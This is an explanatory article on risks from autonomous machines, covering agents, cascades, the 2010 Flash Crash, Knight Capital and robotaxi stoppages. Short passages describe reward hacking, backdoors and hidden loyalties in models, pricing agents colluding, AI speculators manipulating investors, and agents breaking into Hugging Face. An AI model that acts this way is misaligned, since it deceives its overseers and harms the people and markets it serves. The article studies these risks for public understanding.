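# Risks from increasingly autonomous machines: malfunction, harmful goals and societal breakdown

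## What autonomous machines are, and how they could do great harm

Autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A thermostat has a little autonomy, and a driverless taxi has much more. People worry that a highly autonomous machine could do harm, by malfunctioning or by pursuing a harmful goal somebody gave it, before a person can step in. Companies and armies are also using more of these machines alongside each other, so one failure could set off others until basic services or public order break down. These are separate claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

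### Autonomy, agents and multi-agent systems

Much of the recent concern is about AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. Suppose an agent is buying a train ticket to Newport, and a person approves each step. The person approves the Saturday train it finds and the passenger name it enters. But they reject the payment, because the non-refundable ticket is to Newport in Essex and their sister lives in Newport in South Wales.

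Suppose the same person instead types "get me to my sister's in Newport by noon on Saturday, under £80" and closes the laptop. The agent makes the same mistake, but nobody checks the payment page, and the traveller discovers it only after arriving at a station on the wrong side of the country.

The agent was no more capable in the second case than in the first, but no one had a chance to catch the mistake. Autonomy therefore depends as much on how people use and supervise a machine as on the machine itself. It can also increase without anyone noticing. A person who clicks yes forty times without reading has given the agent nearly as much autonomy as one who closed the laptop.

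Ten thousand such agents might use the railway's website before a holiday weekend, each holding seats while it compares trains. The railway's pricing program counts the held seats as demand and raises fares, and the agents respond by buying at once. This can happen even if every agent is doing its own job properly. Together they form a multi-agent system, meaning several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone meant them to cooperate.

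### Who intended the harm

The traveller ended up in Essex because of a malfunction, which is harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Malfunctions can come from a fault, an unforeseen situation or a badly specified goal. One common form in AI models is reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. For example, if the designers score a booking agent on whether a confirmation page appears, it may learn to produce the page without making the booking. Engineers can guard against malfunctions by testing the machine in many conditions, specifying its goal better, capping what it can spend and keeping its actions reversible. Testing has a fair chance of finding a fault, because nobody has deliberately hidden it.

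A planted goal is a harmful aim that someone other than the machine's rightful operator has hidden in its training, code or instructions, such as a buried line that makes a ticketing agent send card numbers to a stranger. It may take the form of a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Or the model may have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. A tester who never happens on a backdoor's trigger sees a well-behaved machine. The defence therefore has to start before testing, by controlling who can alter the training data and code, and whose text the agent treats as an instruction.

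A ticket tout might tell the agent to buy every seat for the weekend under false names and resell them. This is an assigned harmful goal, meaning a harmful aim that a machine's own operator gives it openly. The agent is working as its operator intends, and better testing on the operator's behalf would only make it work better. Protection therefore has to come from somebody else, such as a developer that trains the model to refuse, a railway that limits purchases per card, or the police. Real cases can mix these kinds. For example, a criminal's agent that does far more damage than the criminal wanted has both an assigned harmful goal and a malfunction.

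### What counts as societal breakdown

Societal breakdown means a lasting loss of the services or public order a population depends on, beyond what its institutions can soon restore. Most disasters don't meet this definition. A city that loses power for a day hasn't broken down, even if people died. Even a disaster that kills thousands may not qualify. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, according to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory of industrial accidents, but Indian society continued to function. "Soon" is vague, and how long a loss must last depends on the service. A month without clean water would qualify much more readily than a month without card payments.

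For one machine failure to end in breakdown, four things have to happen in a row. Something fails. The failure spreads, usually as a cascade, a chain in which one failure causes further failures elsewhere. The people who would normally put things right can't, or can't in time. And the loss lasts long enough to do deep social harm. (Some writers argue that a society could also break down slowly, with no one large failure to start it.) In symbols, writing F, S, R and L for failure, spread, failed recovery and lasting harm:

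P(breakdown) = P(F) × P(S given F) × P(R given F and S) × P(L given F, S and R)

If each of the last three factors were one in ten, one failure in a thousand would reach the end of the chain. Those numbers are invented, and it matters more that each factor is a probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating the factors separately, as if the links were unrelated, gives badly wrong results when one cause affects several of them. For example, a network outage that stops a power company's control room from monitoring the grid may also cut off its repair crews' phones. The danger is greatest with a common-mode failure, in which many machines fail at once because they share a design, a supplier or a dependency.

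Still, such chains usually break before they end in catastrophe. According to the encyclopedia entry, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential as Bhopal. None met the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly, which were wind blowing toward people who lived nearby and had not been warned. It is unclear how far this reassurance applies to software. Unlike a chemical plant, one AI model can run as copies in a million places at once, but an operator can stop a program more easily than a cloud of gas.

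### Wiener's machines and Perrow's accidents

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out the modern form of the worry about autonomous machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was answering people who dismissed the danger because they believed a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it.

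Wiener's main argument was about speed. He granted that people can in principle understand and correct any machine, but they may not understand what it is doing until long after it has finished. An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with sound muscles who falls over because nerve damage keeps them from sensing where their limbs are. A factory set to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt an owner who learned six months late that nobody was buying them. A machine that learned strategy from a war game with badly chosen rules could choose a plan that wins on points but leads to the country's destruction.

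This is the reason for the famous warning that, if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, the purpose we put into it had better be the one we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The warning covers malfunctions caused by badly specified goals, but not the ticket tout, who gave the machine exactly the purpose they wanted.

The accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow studied did not require a mistaken purpose. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things failed. Three of them had failed before, the fourth was a new safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse. More than half the core melted.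 According to *Accidents, Normal*, all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours in with a fresh view.

Perrow traced this to two properties of the plant. It was complex, in that its parts could affect one another in ways that no designer had planned and no operator could quickly grasp. It was also tightly coupled, meaning that there was little time or slack to stop a fault in one part from spreading to others. Some systems have only one of these properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, everyone understands why. Somebody can always cover for an absent teacher at a university, because it is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow argued that occasional accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, because such accidents are rare but inherent in the design. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign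 the most dangerous of these systems.

Some engineers think Perrow was too pessimistic. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept his two properties, complexity and tight coupling, but point out that he considered only one remedy, adding backups and safety devices. They agree that this can backfire, as it did in 1966 at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also reduce complexity and loosen the coupling. They attribute the safety of air traffic control to designers who divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Designers can also prepare for an accident without foreseeing all its possible causes, as they do when they equip ships with lifeboats.

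This seems right. Perrow's theory also explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. According to the encyclopedia entry, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger all came from large, avoidable mistakes. The theory still gives us two good questions to ask of any system: can its operators understand what is happening, and do they have time to act? Wiener's point about speed is a special case of the second question, in which the person is the slow part of the system.

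### Failures between agents

Unlike a valve, an agent has a goal, so agents can fail together in more ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

- **Miscoordination**: agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together, as when two self-driving cars make way for an ambulance and one pulls left while the other pulls right.
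- **Conflict**: agents with different goals reach a result that is worse than one they could all have accepted, as when every diner's assistant reserves every table in town so that its user can decide later.
- **Collusion**: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing programs at German petrol stations apparently learned to keep prices up.

The evidence for these examples is uneven. The restaurant case is hypothetical. To test the car case, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American rule of yielding to the right and another on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experimenters had largely designed the conflict into the test, but the result does show that two machines can each follow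 their own rules faultlessly and still block the road. The petrol station case is real, and adopting the programs raised profit margins by 28% where two competitors faced each other.

More capable models should reduce miscoordination because they communicate better. Hammond and colleagues don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may make both worse. Higher petrol prices are far from societal breakdown. These failures matter mainly for the second link of the chain, because they let problems spread among machines that all pass their individual tests.

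### How much agents do unaided in late 2026

The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure describes how hard a task is, though people often misread it as how long an agent can run alone; agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

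The horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can finish measured by how long those tasks take a person, has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours on software tasks. It put the horizon of that model's successor, released two and a half months later, at about twelve hours, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

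Agents appear to manage shorter tasks in everyday work inside the AI companies than in METR's tests. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They managed 79% of the jobs that consisted of checking on a training run, but failed 75% of the complex coding jobs for inference, the running of finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) requires 80% reliability instead of 50% and gets horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to figures relayed by Faisal. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Much of the gap is probably due to METR's use of self-contained problems with answers that a computer can check. METR acknowledges that real jobs are messier.

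Neither set of numbers puts an upper limit on the harm agents can do. A success rate measures useful work, and an unsupervised agent can do damage by failing at a task. Low reliability on office tasks also did not prevent OpenAI agents from breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The weakness most directly relevant to autonomy is in judgment, which is also most of what a person contributes by approving each step. Faisal reports that when METR had models design new evaluations for its own research, its staff found none of them good enough to use, although one recent model was "borderline above the bar" and every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

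## Trading programs that disrupted the stock market in 2010 and 2012

The trading programs that disrupted the US stock market in 2010 and 2012 were much simpler than AI agents. They followed fixed rules and had no judgment. But they were highly autonomous, because firms let them buy and sell without a person approving each order. Exchanges record the time, price and accounts for every trade, so investigators could reconstruct both failures almost second by second.

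### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in a little over half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. Their findings form part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timeline at length.

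The trouble began with E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the seller gains if the market falls. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

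This rule is reasonable on an ordinary day. High volume usually means plenty of willing buyers, so a seller who accounts for a small part of it shouldn't move the price much. But many of the first buyers on 6 May were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and hold little for long. They soon started selling too, often to one another. Trading the same contracts repeatedly raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. The fund's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

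Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and immediately sold shares, or funds that track the S&P 500, to profit from the price gap. This spread the selling to the stock market.

By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, worth $1.9 billion. At 2:45:28 the standing offers to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

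Many individual shares kept falling. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, or instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level, so each fall set off more sales. Meanwhile, computerized traders were pulling out of the market, as the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported, and the Dow Jones index dropped more than 600 points within 15 minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Someone sold shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, for one cent.

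By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop, and most shares had returned to sensible prices. The Dow finished the day down 347 points. Exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades, including those made at one cent. Markets are unusual in that much of the damage exists only as records that someone can reverse.

### The dispute over what caused the crash

James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, blamed the fund and called the crash "a case of sloppy order execution" in the Los Angeles Times. But Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and sellers were already struggling to find buyers before the fund's big order arrived.

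High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the CME's records of E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in the price, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the earlier days.

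I don't think this clears the fast traders, because they could have made things worse without changing their behaviour.

Together, the fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, either on 6 May or on the days before. Even with the slower market makers included, the total stayed below 6,000, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Shortly before the five-second pause, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell much further as they sold. The slower market makers held on to theirs until after the pause. Quick selling, which does little harm on a quiet day, can do a lot when hardly anyone is buying. Kirilenko and colleagues don't claim to show how much harm it did, because prices and holdings affect each other and their method can't separate cause from effect.

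Other researchers have looked for other causes. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed orders designed to trade immediately, which would make it less likely to have caused the crash. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They suggested that the usual link between the prices of E-minis and of the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara found warning signs in the pattern of orders hours before the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market on the day of the crash and on other days by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel.

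These explanations are mostly compatible. The fund's order was probably the biggest single cause, and it did so much damage because few traders were able or willing to buy what the fund was selling. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on an economic theory to explain how this can happen without any bad news about companies. Standing ready to buy costs money, so market makers keep only enough capacity for normal days.

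### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a large American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its programs made millions of trades that nobody wanted, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

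The code belonged to Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

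In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new program for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, so on the eighth the flag still switched on Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

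Knight could have caught this before trading opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

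Senior staff soon noticed a huge position building up in an account that had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which reactivated Power Peg on those as well.

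By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short (sold shares it didn't own) about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, the price had moved by more than 10% and Knight had accounted for more than half of all trading. The losses brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, in 2013.

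The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the incident. Knight had also had a less costly warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't consider whether its other programs could also send bad orders.

Both disasters were malfunctions, but they call for different defences. A test of Power Peg would have revealed the fault in Knight's program. In the Flash Crash, the fund's program sold at the rate it was given, the fast traders kept their holdings small, and the stop-loss orders sold at the prices investors had chosen. A firm could have tested any of these programs alone and found nothing wrong.

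The Knight case also supports Wiener's point about off switches. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to disconnect the router, but they had no guidance on when to do so and didn't understand what it was doing.

### How a fall in prices feeds itself

A small calculation shows why some falls stay small and others turn into crashes. Suppose that each 1% fall in a price triggers selling that lowers it by a further g%. An initial fall of d then causes a second fall of gd, which causes a third of g²d, and so on. If g is below 1, the falls add up to a finite total:

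total fall = d + gd + g²d + … = d/(1 − g)

Take an initial fall of 1%. If g is 0.5, the further falls are 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total is 2%. If g is 0.9, they shrink much more slowly, and the total is 10%. If g is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and the total has no limit in the model. (Real prices can't fall below zero, and bargain hunters usually step in long before that.)

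The total fall is very sensitive to g when g is close to 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the fall only from 2% to about 2.2%, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the fall from 10% to 20%. A few more traders with the same selling rule can therefore make little difference when g is low but cause a much larger fall when g is already close to 1.

The value of g depends on how much people and programs sell when the price drops and how far each sale moves the price. If half the buyers leave, each sale moves the price roughly twice as far, so g roughly doubles. On 6 May, standing offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their morning level, so even a weak tendency to sell on bad news could have pushed g above 1 for a while. A fixed g is too simple for a real crash, because g rises as buyers leave and falls as they return.

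The fund's program created a similar loop through trading volume. It sold at a rate of 9%, or about one new contract for every 11 that changed hands. If traders had resold each of its contracts about 11 times within a minute, those trades alone would have been enough to make the program sell another.

Knight's failure was different because its router kept pushing prices regardless of how they moved, which corresponds to a large d in the model. Other traders apparently didn't react strongly enough to turn this into a marketwide crash, though Knight traded in only 154 stocks and bought about as much as it sold.

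### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops or slows trading after a sharp price move. It interrupts the chain of rapid reactions and gives buyers time to return, which lowers g. The circuit breaker that stopped E-mini trading on 6 May was designed to trigger when a run of stop-loss orders was about to move the price by more than 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction.

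The best evidence for circuit breakers from that day is that a fall in prices that had been speeding up for minutes ended with a five-second pause in trading. This is impressive, but it is only one case, and E-minis had become so cheap by then that buyers might have been about to return anyway.

A halt can also fail, as happened the same afternoon. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several companies' shares, including Procter & Gamble and Accenture, but other exchanges didn't. Orders moved to those exchanges, which may have had fewer buyers, according to CME Group, the CME's owner. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15 and Accenture at 2:47:54, when E-minis had been recovering for well over a minute. CME Group had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked better than a competitor's, but the times of the trades support its account.

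Halts can even encourage selling, because a trader who expects the market to close has a reason to sell first. In January 2016, China introduced a marketwide circuit breaker, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the circuit breaker that day. The two limits were probably too close together, since anyone still holding shares after the pause knew that the final halt was near.

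Short pauses seem worth having if they apply everywhere the same shares trade and don't give people a reason to rush. In a case like Knight's, it would have been better to cut off the one firm than to pause trading for everyone. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to have controls that block orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and decided they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

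### AI traders that act alike

Central banks now worry that AI could raise g by making traders react in the same way at the same time. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this concern about traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data. He also warned that AI agents could speed up bank runs by moving deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). That month, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for dangers to the whole financial system, considered what could happen when many agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

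Trading programs can act alike even when they use different models. Three different models with the same instruction to sell after a 5% loss will sell together, while copies of one model with different instructions may not. Regulators who only counted how many firms used each model would miss this. An April 2025 Bank of England paper suggested that AI could also reduce herding among traders through better risk management and more personalized investment strategies, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*.

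Some investors buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, which raises g. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein suggesting that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate such investors. Some of the agents involved could then profit from a crash.

So far, these are mostly warnings about the future. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, noted in *Agents of change* that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this "could change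 quickly". By November 2026 Hall was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations, focusing on herding that could deepen a selloff, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which design features lead agents to herd. This is a sensible way to look for failures that appear only when programs interact. It is less clear how well simulated agents predict how real ones will behave, since real agents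 will have different instructions and real money at stake.

Breeden also doubts that a person can realistically supervise everything an agent does, and has raised the idea of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a possible shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough. A switch that stopped all trading would work like the five-second pause in 2010. Stopping only the AI traders would be riskier, because it would remove buyers as well as sellers. If AI agents were the market's main buyers by then, the remaining sales could move prices much further after the agents were switched off, as happened in 2010 when computerized traders pulled out.

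## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

Driverless taxis generally stop when their software can't work out how to proceed, which can leave them blocking the road. Twice within four months, a large part of a fleet stopped in one city on one evening. Cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Cars run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stalled in Wuhan, a large city in central China, in March 2026, without a power cut.

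### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car sends staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits for a reply.

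These staff, called remote assistants, answer questions from the cars, and the software can reject their advice, as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that the first traffic signals failed around noon and that its cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began bringing cars in because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed down, and some cars sat waiting at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to its depots. The filing doesn't explain why the requests didn't surge until five hours after the first signals failed.

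The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but it seems to have counted stops instead of cars. According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo said some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It has not disclosed how long its cars blocked traffic.

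Staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA, though Waymo noted that some of these had parked out of the way of traffic. Police or firefighters moved two cars. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

City dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo apologized at a city hearing in March 2026 and agreed that it relied too much on emergency workers to remove its cars.

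Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports this. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. They had worked well in smaller outages, but Waymo hadn't adjusted them for a much larger fleet.

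Before Waymo published its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated about possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connections, or the cars might have rejected all the advice they received. Or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many, which can lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear that kind of jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if their system treats each car separately.

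### How a queue can take over a fleet

Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote assistants it had for each car. In February 2026 it disclosed that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. That figure doesn't show how many were available on 20 December, or how often assistants receive requests from cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless vehicle companies the office asked refused to say how often their staff intervene.

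The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 20 remote assistants. Each request takes one minute to answer, so the staff can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help about once every 100 minutes, which produces eight requests a minute and leaves the staff idle more than half the time. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, more than 20 requests will arrive in the same minute only about once a week, and the staff will soon catch up. After seeing months of such records, a manager could reasonably conclude that 20 assistants were enough.

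Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car asks for help every 10 minutes. Now 80 requests arrive each minute and the staff answer 20, so the backlog initially grows by the difference, 60 cars a minute. The growth slows down later, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If B cars are waiting, then:

growth of the backlog per minute = (800 − B)/10 − 20

After 10 minutes, about 380 cars are waiting. After half an hour about 570 are, and the number levels off at 600, where the formula gives zero. Three-quarters of the fleet is then stopped at any moment. A car that joins the queue waits half an hour for an answer that takes one minute to give, drives for about 10 minutes and gets stuck again.

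The change is sudden, as it was with falling prices in the stock market. As long as each car asks no more than once every 40 minutes, the staff can keep up. If the cars ask twice as often as that, half the fleet ends up waiting. (San Francisco may never have got this bad. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many of its cars were waiting at the worst moment.)

Twenty people are enough for 800 cars because the cars normally need help at different times. A blackout gives all of them the same problem at once. This is a common-mode failure, and the human backup can't protect against it because the cars share that backup. Human drivers also cause jams when traffic lights go out, as they did in San Francisco, but each driver decides when to cross, so they don't all have to wait for the same few people.

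Hiring enough staff for the worst day would be expensive. The company in the example would need 80 assistants, 72 of whom would usually have nothing to do. It is cheaper to make the cars send fewer requests, which is mainly what Waymo did. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there cross dark signals with fewer requests. Waymo also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead signals. The alert could help a great deal, because a queue grows fastest at the start. In the example, nearly half the fleet is stuck within 10 minutes, while Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged.

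Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, though it is unclear how much safety the checks add. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to the Markey report. A blackout label covers a whole region, so if someone applied it wrongly, every car there would drive less cautiously at once.

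### The Wuhan stoppage

Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 about robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police said nobody was hurt, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

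*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how one passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stranded when the car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. Nobody answered Lu's repeated calls to customer service. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, lasted nearly two hours.

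Baidu has not published the cause, and the police called it only a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central computers and that the driving software was working. This fits Lu's experience, since the car finally moved out of the main lanes after the in-car emergency call system responded. Another passenger reached customer service within seconds by pressing the car's emergency button, and the agent blamed a network failure, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If that call went over the ordinary mobile network, the fault was more likely in Baidu's systems. But this is a guess based on a few passengers' accounts.

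Whatever the fault in Wuhan was, Baidu's cars probably stopped by design. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that the fault had triggered a "safe stop" mechanism whose designers may not have considered what would happen to traffic if many cars used it at once. If so, the two fleets were held up for different reasons. More staff would have helped in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars could reach the company but had to wait for a person. It might have made no difference in Wuhan, where Baidu's cars may have been unable to reach the company properly.

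In April the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, so companies couldn't add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to other cities, according to Parashuraman's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Baidu's service in Wuhan was also suspended, but its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running. Regulators completed a safety review of the whole industry in late June, then gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

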